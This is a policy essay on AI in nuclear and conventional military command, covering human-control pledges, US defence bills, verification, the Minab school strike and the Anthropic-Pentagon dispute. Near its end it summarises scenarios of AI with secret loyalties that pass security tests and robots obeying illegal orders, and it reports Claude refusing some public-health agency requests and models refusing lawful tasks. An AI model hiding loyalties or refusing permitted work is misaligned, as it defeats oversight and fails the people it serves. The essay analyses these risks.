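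India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control, a phrase that could cover alert levels and targets as well as use. Pakistan supports human control over decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. It also endorsed the document from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI, which repeats the wording the three Western powers used in 2022.

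| Statement | Could a machine decide to launch? | Could software carry out a leader's order without a crew? | Could AI write the leader's briefing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | No | No | Yes, if people are involved in every critical step |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| China, 2025 | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| India, 2026 | No | Probably | Yes |
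| Russia, 2026 | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
| United States, 2026 | No | No | Yes, if a person is involved |

None of these statements would keep AI out of the leader's briefing, so the danger of a mistaken order remains under all of them. Britain's Defence AI Strategy of June 2022 is unusually explicit about this. It promises human political control of the country's nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

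### What counts as a human decision

Even the ban on a machine deciding to launch has a loophole. Lowther and McGiffin maintain that a response the president chose in advance counts as a human decision. If it does, a government could switch on the automatic system they propose and still claim human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, although nobody would have judged whether the attack that triggered it was real.

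A stricter rule would require a person to authorise each launch after the event that prompted it. It would rule out Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode but still allow Britain's letters to its submarines, because the officers on board would decide after an attack whether the letter's conditions applied.

"Informing" is harder to define. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that states have not fully spelled out which actions are critical to informing and executing a decision. It adds that "human control" might mean a human in the loop to one country and a human on the loop to another. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets, and an intelligence summary has no target. A human in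 the loop for a summary might be an analyst who checks every claim against the original evidence, or one who glances at the text and forwards it.

The false report about the Chinese ship shows how little the requirement might achieve. The analyst's involvement might well have satisfied the 2022 wording, but the analyst did not catch the error.

The commander of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and helped to interpret vast streams of data (quoted in Daryl Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026). The commander did not say whether any of this analysis reaches the president. If it does, the administration's promise to keep a human in the loop must allow people to work from data that software has sifted. That is a reasonable way to handle more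 data than anyone could read, but some data will be filtered out without anyone seeing it.

Countries do not agree on what NC3 includes. Su and colleagues explain that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition also covers the infrastructure for threat awareness, planning and decision-making. If both countries agreed to keep AI out of NC3, the United States might have to remove it from far more systems than China would.

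A person also needs enough time to make a real decision. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think such pressure gives Pakistan a strong reason to use more AI. A person with 30 seconds could authorise a launch and satisfy any of the rules above, but would probably have to accept the software's assessment.

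### Where codes enter American law

Congress put a version of the principle into section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, the annual law that sets military policy. The section makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision on nuclear use. It also protects the validation of communications from command authorities, which must include the authentication codes crews use to check a launch order.

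The clause about validation may be a stronger barrier than the one about human action. Suppose a machine held the authentication codes and sent a valid order by itself. Two officers would still turn their keys, which is a positive human action. But the crews' check would no longer show that the order came from a command authority, so the machine would have compromised the validation of communications.

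Section 1638 concerns America's own use of AI and would not affect a hostile AI that tried to steal the codes. It does not require anyone to change or split them. It is a statement of what "should not" happen rather than a prohibition, and it does not cover the accuracy of the information a president uses to decide.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a firmer rule in June 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act would ban AI and autonomous systems from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Markey, Representative Lieu and two colleagues, one from each party, had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft covers autonomous systems as well as AI, so a government could not easily avoid the ban by building an automatic launch system with simple,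 old-fashioned software.

The committee's ban would still let AI choose targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a broader bill on 2 June that, according to Liang, would ban AI from nuclear targeting. Suppose AI selected 12 cities for a retaliatory strike and the president approved the list. The committee's text would allow this because the president decided to launch, but Gillibrand's bill would forbid using AI to select the cities.

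Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), also sets conditions for "high-consequence" uses of AI. An official no lower than an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each use in writing. Before approval, the department would have to test the system under realistic conditions, review its legality, document its known failures and write procedures for operators to override it. It would also have to keep records for later investigations. Congress would receive notice 15 days before the military first used such a system, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

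These conditions might apply to the software that briefs a president, but the bill's wording is ambiguous. Its definition of high-consequence AI mentions any use relating to NC3. The narrower list of uses that the defence secretary must put in this category includes the selection of nuclear targets, the execution of a launch, and support for lethal targeting decisions, but not early warning or general intelligence summaries. A secretary who wanted to avoid the extra checks could say that including those uses was optional.

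Neither proposal is law. The committee approved its version of the defence act by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). On 14 July a motion to take it up in the full Senate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) reports that the full House had passed its own version by mid-October.

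On 8 December the two chambers released new versions of the bill. The House text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the chambers had not yet settled all their differences. The launch ban will have legal force only if it is in the text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

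### Why a rival cannot check

Even if every nuclear state adopted the same precise rule, none of them could tell whether the others were obeying it. Saltini and Pan see no simple way to verify such commitments. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, also warns that countries may be unable to verify human control of one another's weapons.

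Arms control has worked best with large objects. A missile silo takes a long time to build, and satellites can photograph it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, also allowed inspectors to visit bases and count warheads before it expired in 2026. A program that sends launch orders would be harder to check because it might fit on a memory card, and its owner could copy it to a hidden site or replace it minutes after inspectors left.

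A permitted system might also differ from a banned one by a single setting. Lowther and McGiffin's manual and automatic modes would use the same sensors, software and communication links. An inspector who found the system in manual mode on Monday would not know whether it was still in that mode on Tuesday.

Cryptography could help a little. A government could calculate a digital fingerprint of its command software, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors who found the same fingerprint on a later visit would know the program matched the copy they had already examined. But they would learn nothing about other computers, and they would first have to read some of the country's most secret software.

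No government is likely to let inspectors check whether a machine holds its launch codes. To prove that none did, the government would have to reveal to a rival where it kept the codes and who could reach them. An inspector who understood how launch orders reached the missiles would also know where to block those orders.

Inspection would also be slow, because American NC3 has more than 200 component systems. A team that examined one a week would need four or five years. Many programs would have changed by then, and the AI in them might be several generations newer.

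Rivals can learn something from budgets, contracts, exercises and officers' public testimony. They might notice if a country closed its launch centres and sent the crews home, but they could not easily discover that a program had begun writing the crews' orders. A government would struggle to prove that an automatic system was on, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, and it would find it just as hard to prove that one was off.

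### Letting a country check itself

A country can check its own systems without revealing anything to a rival. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out regular, independent fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. It argues that rules about human control are not enough because AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, all of which affect what leaders believe.

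Older reviews may have relied on assumptions that AI undermines. The Nuclear Threat Initiative mentions three: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. It also says that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

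The Federation of American Scientists' memo has a more detailed plan for the United States. Defence and nuclear agencies would write a common method for assessing AI in NC3 and warhead maintenance. They would measure how often a model produced made-up facts when given data similar to what it would process in service. They would also run test attacks on the system to see how it and its operators responded.

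The most useful part of the plan is testing AI together with the people who would use it, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. The West Point cadets did well in a short aircraft test, but a warning officer at the end of a night shift might do much worse. Such tests could also show whether a person reviewing the AI's output caught its errors or merely approved them.

The memo also proposes adding the Pentagon's AI office and its advanced research agency, DARPA, to the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body of senior officials that approves requirements and trade-offs for nuclear weapons. According to the memo, the council lacks expertise in AI. The two offices could join a subcommittee without a change in the law.

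Codes could make part of a fail-safe review much more exact. Reviewers could establish whether any program could obtain everything needed for a valid launch order, which is a more precise question than whether a human is in control. They would trace each code from its origin to the weapon and list every person and device able to read it on the way. The Air Force could also extend its split-knowledge rule, which already covers individuals and courier teams, to software.

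Reviewers could check information in a similar way, by tracing each statement in an old presidential briefing back to its sensor or source and noting every point where software had selected, translated or summarised the material. Officials caught the mistake about the Chinese ship this way, but a review could catch such mistakes before a crisis, when no aircraft were in the air.

Governments would probably keep the results of a review secret, as the United States does with most of its assessments. Reviewers might also flatter the officials who commissioned the review, or their findings might be out of date within months. Reviews also need qualified staff. Liang reports that the Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check autonomous and AI systems, while the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

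### A limit on risk

Saltini and Pan would rather have governments limit the chance of an accidental launch than specify where in the process people must be involved. They model their limit of 1 in 10 million a year on the regulation of American nuclear power stations. American regulators once relied mainly on lists of required safety features. In the 1970s they began to calculate the chances of different accidents, and they expanded this work after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By 1986 they had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation.

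A rule of this kind sets a limit and lets each state choose how to meet it. Saltini and Pan borrow the regulator's example of a skydiver, whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet whether a ripcord or an automatic device opens it. A nuclear state could meet its limit by improving its sensors, adding human checks or removing AI from some tasks. The limit would apply equally to floppy disks and the newest AI, so governments would not need to rewrite it whenever the technology changed.

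But nobody could confirm from experience that the risk was below 1 in 10 million a year. To be 95% confident of that, a country would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch. The benchmark for reactors has the same problem, since 400 reactors would need 7,500 years to show that they met it. Engineers instead count smaller failures, such as faulty pumps and valves, and calculate how often they would combine into a disaster. Militaries can count false alarms too, but they have very few examples of leaders deciding whether to believe one.

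Saltini and Pan admit that the method deals poorly with human behaviour and organisational culture. Those were the main causes of the Minot incident, in which crews had grown used to skipping checks. A calculation based on the written procedures would have greatly underestimated the risk.

The absolute figure may therefore be of little use, but comparisons between two designs could be quite reliable. In the earlier example of an AI that raised false alarms, the risk of a mistaken launch was 20 times higher when operators checked the alarms with the same software that had raised them. That ratio would stay the same if there were ten times as many false alarms, because both risks would rise by the same factor. A government could use such a calculation to decide which use of AI to drop first.

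Saltini and Pan also propose a broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war. This could conflict with the numerical limit. If the risk without AI were 1 in 10,000 a year and AI halved it, the new system would meet the broader goal, but its risk would still be 500 times the limit. Rejecting the AI would then make an accidental launch more likely. The broader goal is the better test for a single piece of software, while the limit is a reason to fix the rest of the system.

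A rival would find it hard to verify either a rule of human authorisation or a numerical limit on risk. Saltini and Pan think broad safety goals are more practical than detailed rules, partly because countries could hardly check such rules for something as intangible as AI. But to check a claimed risk of 1 in 10 million, an inspector would need to know about every safeguard and how often it failed. That is even more than the inspector would need to know to confirm that a person authorised each launch. Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to research methods of calculating the risk, and the two countries might be able to compare methods without exchanging results.

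### Are unchecked promises worth having?

Sceptics can fairly say that these promises require no sacrifice from a government that never intended to automate its launches, and that a government secretly intending to do so could make them too. Russia and Pakistan made some of their statements in reply to a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, and such resolutions do not bind states. Saltini and Pan think promises may even do harm if they create a false sense of security and governments neglect the remaining risks.

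A promise might still influence what a military buys. An official ordering a new command system needs to know whether an officer must release each message. If policy requires it, engineers will design the software, equipment and training around that step, and removing it years later would be expensive. The American commitment has also survived a change of president, which matters because command systems take many years to build. But there is little public evidence that it has affected contracts, and it has not stopped Strategic Command from making AI integral to its analysis.

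A promise to require human authorisation may also help in a crisis. A leader who believes a person in the rival capital must approve a launch has good reason to telephone and explain, for example, that a missile test has gone wrong. If the leader believes a machine will respond automatically, the call may seem pointless and striking first may seem safer. But a leader who distrusts the rival might not believe its promise, and distrust is likely to be worst in a crisis.

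A government that automated its launch system to deter an enemy would have to break its promise of human authorisation openly, because the system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. A government that automated out of fear for its own survival would not have this reason to reveal the system. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years, perhaps because its leaders wanted assurance that they could wait to see whether a warning was real and still retaliate if they were killed.

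Su and colleagues suggest starting with small, achievable steps, such as having nuclear states name the features of AI systems that they consider destabilising. They also see launch on warning as a possible area for progress, because the risks are especially clear when a government might fire on the basis of AI-generated information. But they find that states have so far been holding on to that option more firmly.

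## What this means for AI in the rest of military command

Nuclear strikes are so rare that one person can keep the right to order them, and a launch can require codes, safes and crews. Conventional strikes are frequent, so commanders delegate the decisions to many officers, and most strikes need no code.

A government could require each officer to enter a personal code before a strike, so that software could never order one alone. The 2026 war with Iran gives some idea of how much this would achieve.

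### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). A single officer approving 1,000 targets one at a time over 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each.

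Typing a code might take five of those seconds. The code would prove that the officer had consented, but it would not give the officer time to find a recent picture of the building or ask who used it.

No force would rely on a single officer, and 50 working at once would each have 72 minutes per target. Planners choose many of a war's first targets long before it starts. The 86 seconds is therefore a measure of pace, and nobody has published how long officers actually spent on each target. Extra officers help only if they check different evidence, because all 50 can miss the same wrong entry in a shared database.

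Habit would weaken the codes too. Few missile officers have ever entered a code for a real launch, while a targeting officer might enter dozens in a shift and soon do it without thinking.

Codes would be more useful for working out afterwards what went wrong. The software could calculate each approval code from the target's location, the time and the evidence on the officer's screen, so investigators could later establish exactly what the officer had approved. Unlike a personal code, the software could also test the evidence, by refusing any approval if the latest picture of the target was more than, say, 90 days old.

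### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Erfan (2026) reports in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

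Erfan's headline overstates the evidence. His newsletter, which is openly hostile to the Trump administration, relays a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed overreliance on AI, but also flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

Several years before the war, an American analyst recorded in a digital tool that the site, which intelligence listed as military, had changed. The tool was not linked to the database that the military used to choose targets, so the information never reached commanders. This account also comes from Bloomberg, as relayed by a Russian state broadcaster in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Shafirko, 2026).

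Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. If the database still listed the school as military, Maven may have worked as designed, but on bad data. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but people who make such decisions can still trust the software too much.

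More AI might even have helped, because a program that searched every intelligence tool for each target could have found the analyst's note. A personal approval code probably wouldn't have helped, because an officer who believed the site was military would have entered it.

The military opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but delayed a review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Until it does, outsiders can't tell what Maven displayed, who approved the target or how long the approval took, so they can't say how much AI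 was to blame.

### How a conventional war can reach the nuclear decision

Iran has no nuclear weapons, but in a war with a country that has them, AI in conventional forces could help cause a nuclear launch without using a launch code.

One way AI in conventional command could affect nuclear decisions is through shared equipment. American missile-warning satellites detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, and the Pentagon has discussed connecting its nuclear and conventional command systems more closely. Suppose software in a conventional headquarters wrongly labels a convoy of lorries as mobile missile launchers. On a separate network, the mistake might waste a few bombs, but on a shared one, the label could reach the officers who brief the president on nuclear threats. They might not know that it came from a program built for something else.

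A fast conventional campaign could also destroy part of a rival's nuclear force by accident, since some bombers, radars and command posts serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If an attacker hit 1,000 targets in a day and planners had missed the nuclear role of 1% of them, it would hit ten such sites. The other side might take this as preparation for a nuclear first strike and launch its nuclear weapons before it lost more of its force. The risk exists without AI, as India's 2025 missile strike on an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres suggests, but AI lets a force choose targets faster than people can consider what else is nearby.

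The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a February meeting of more than 60 specialists, raises the same concern as Shanahan, that a country might fire early if AI could find its hidden weapons. One panellist defended the delay before a government responds to a possible escalation, which the summary calls "decision latency", because it leaves time for diplomacy. By contrast, the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy aims for speed.

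The nuclear model could work quite well for a few conventional strikes. Attacks on a nuclear power's leaders, missile bases or warning radars should be rare enough for senior officials to consider one at a time. Targeting software could lock these sites and unlock one only after two officials had made separate inquiries and entered their codes. This would not protect a site that nobody had recognised as nuclear. Somebody would also have to keep the list of locked sites up to date, which apparently did not happen with the target database at Minab.

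### Fewer people who can refuse

Multi-party control protects against a rogue order because several people have to agree. A code can enforce the number of holders without ensuring that they are human.

An immediate launch of American land-based missiles normally needs at least six people: the president, the duty officer who checks the president's identity, and two officers in each of two launch centres. If software took over the identity check and a machine replaced one officer in each centre, the codes and the two votes would stay the same, but only three people would need to agree. If machines replaced the other two officers as well, only the president would be left.

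*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, makes a similar argument about seizing power. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to obey them, which spreads power among many people. A leader who replaced those people with loyal AI would no longer need their cooperation.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government under pressure from a rival buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. In some circumstances the robots would carry out illegal orders. Forethought also warns of AI with secret loyalties, which could pass security tests and later serve whoever built it. If machines secretly loyal to one person held enough shares of a launch code, that person would control all of them, even though the shares were supposed to have independent holders.

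Forethought was writing about coups, not nuclear launches, and said in 2025 that the danger depended on AI far more capable than any that existed then. But software that checks an identity or writes a message is much easier to build than a robot soldier, so human checks could disappear from a launch system long before they disappeared from an army.

A fair objection is that missile crews exercise little judgement anyway. Blair called them "virtual automatons", and a machine might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened officer. Forethought expects pressure to build military AI that follows the law. But crews receive no explanation with an order, so a machine in their place would have no more basis than an officer for judging the order illegal.

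People have also mattered in ways that no procedure required. Petrov distrusted a warning that his computers rated highly reliable, and Arkhipov disagreed with two officers who had heard the same explosions. Two copies of an AI model will usually respond the same way to the same message. If four copies replaced four officers, both launch votes would remain, but they would reflect something closer to a single judgement.

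The same loss can happen among staff who never handle a code. Analysts, translators and message clerks sometimes notice that something is wrong, and they can tell a colleague or, later, an investigator. Erfan says the Pentagon's civilian-protection office was "gutted" before the Minab strike. If so, there were fewer people whose job was to ask what was in the building.

When Strategic Air Command let one of two missile officers sleep, it made up for the missing person by moving the unlocking code out of the launch centre. The military could similarly give someone elsewhere a share of the code each time a machine replaced a person, but it would then have to reach another person during an attack.

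### A supplier that sets conditions

The companies that supply military AI can also try to limit its use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. By January 2026 its terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

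In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. These reasons appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

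The Pentagon's main reply was that the law already sets limits and a supplier should not add its own. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. The Republic reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wanted a "reliable, steady partner" as the military gave more autonomy to swarms of drones and other machines. He traced the dispute to a debate about Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system.

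Accounts of that debate differ. Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that Michael asked in early December whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the question came up in January and concerned an intercontinental ballistic missile. People familiar with the administration say that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view told Semafor that the company had offered to accommodate missile defence.

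If the administration's version is right, the military would have needed a company's consent within minutes. That would have all the problems of requiring a second official to approve a nuclear launch, with the added problem that voters can't remove a company's chief executive. The company might also know nothing of the classified evidence, though it would know more than most officials about how its model fails.

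The existing contract gave Anthropic no such role. The California court found that the company could not enforce its limits technically, see how the Pentagon used Claude, or alter or shut down a model once it was in service. Anthropic had only the Pentagon's promise, as if the Pentagon held every share of a split code. Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time of the Minab strike, but The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

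On 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a legal category for the danger that an adversary will sabotage national security systems.

Two courts then disagreed. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

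In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly insists on limits is not the kind of supply-chain risk the law covers.

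In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided on the request by mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

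The majority's worry about reliability would be serious in nuclear command. At a hearing in May, Judge Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Judge Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A model that refused a lawful task at the wrong moment would break the "always" half of the always/never rule. The commercial version of Claude did something similar on a small scale in 2025, when it refused some requests from the US public health agency. But as Anthropic argued, an unpredictable model is also a poor choice for killing people without supervision.

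A supplier's limits are a weak safeguard because the military needs only one willing supplier. If each of five suppliers had an 80% chance of refusing, there would still be a 67% chance that at least one agreed. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no single company can build hidden loyalties into all of it. This is sensible, but it also lets a government more easily replace a company that refuses.

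### Rules for weapons that choose their own targets

American rules require less human involvement in conventional strikes than in nuclear ones. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials have to review most such weapons before development and again before use. US policy still requires "positive human actions" for nuclear weapons.

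In January 2026 Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. A supplier that accepts the clause can't hold the military to a stricter standard than the law, so the safeguards depend heavily on the department's own rules and on how it interprets "appropriate".

Even a complete ban on autonomous weapons would probably not have prevented the Minab strike. Tomahawks fly to targets that a military has already chosen, and Petraeus may be right that a person approved this target. Software that only recommends targets can influence who dies as much as a weapon that selects its own, but it is regulated much less.

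### Sorting the tasks

The specialists who met in February sorted the nuclear uses of AI into eight groups, from weapons research to directing forces. They thought using AI for research might be less risky, while using it to support decisions could pose extreme risks. They also objected to dividing people into supporters and opponents of AI, because some parts of nuclear command already use it.

It helps to sort individual tasks by whether people can undo an error and whether someone can check the AI's output against separate evidence before it does harm.

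| Task | Can people undo an error? | Can someone check it independently in time? | Suitable role for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Usually | Yes, by inspecting the part | Predicting faults |
| Translation | Until somebody acts on it | Usually, with a second translator | First drafts |
| Warning | Not after a launch | Only if the president waits for other sensors | An addition to separate sensors |
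| Writing options | Not after a strike | Yes in peacetime, hardly in six minutes | Preparing plans in advance |
| Order validation | Not after a launch | Yes, by comparing codes | Raising doubts, never approving |
| Release | No | No | None |

Maintenance is the safest place to start using AI. If software wrongly predicts that a generator will fail, a technician loses an afternoon inspecting it. The risk grows if the software can act on its own predictions, because one error could take many missiles out of service at once. The specialists' summary warns against such "function creep", in which a tool approved for a low-risk job is gradually used for a more sensitive one.

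Translation is usually easy to check, but a mistranslated threat could do great harm in a crisis. A second translator working from the original recording, without seeing the software's version, would catch most serious errors within minutes. That delay is worth accepting for a message between heads of state.

Whether AI is safe in early warning is harder to judge because it depends on launch policy. Radar can check a satellite alarm, but under a launch-on-warning policy the president may have to start deciding before that check arrives. The same software is much safer in a country that is willing to wait.

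The case for using AI to write military options also depends on when it writes them. Lawyers and planners can spend months checking a war plan that software drafts before a crisis, looking for mistakes and for peaceful options it has left out. If the software drafts the plan during an attack, the president may be the first person to read it carefully.

Order validation is a poor use of AI, even though people can easily check the result. Comparing two codes is so simple that AI has little to add, and an error could launch a missile or block a genuine order. AI could still flag unusual-looking orders, as long as a flag only prompted someone to check the order and the absence of a flag never counted as approval.

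Nuclear release fails both tests, since nobody can recall a missile or check the decision after launch. A conventional strike is also irreversible for the people at the target, but the military can add staff to allow more time for checks beforehand. If an independent check took 30 minutes, 1,000 targets a day would need 21 officers on duty around the clock, or 63 people in three shifts, which is a small number for a force able to strike so many targets. Under launch on warning, the president would still have only a few minutes, however many staff were added.
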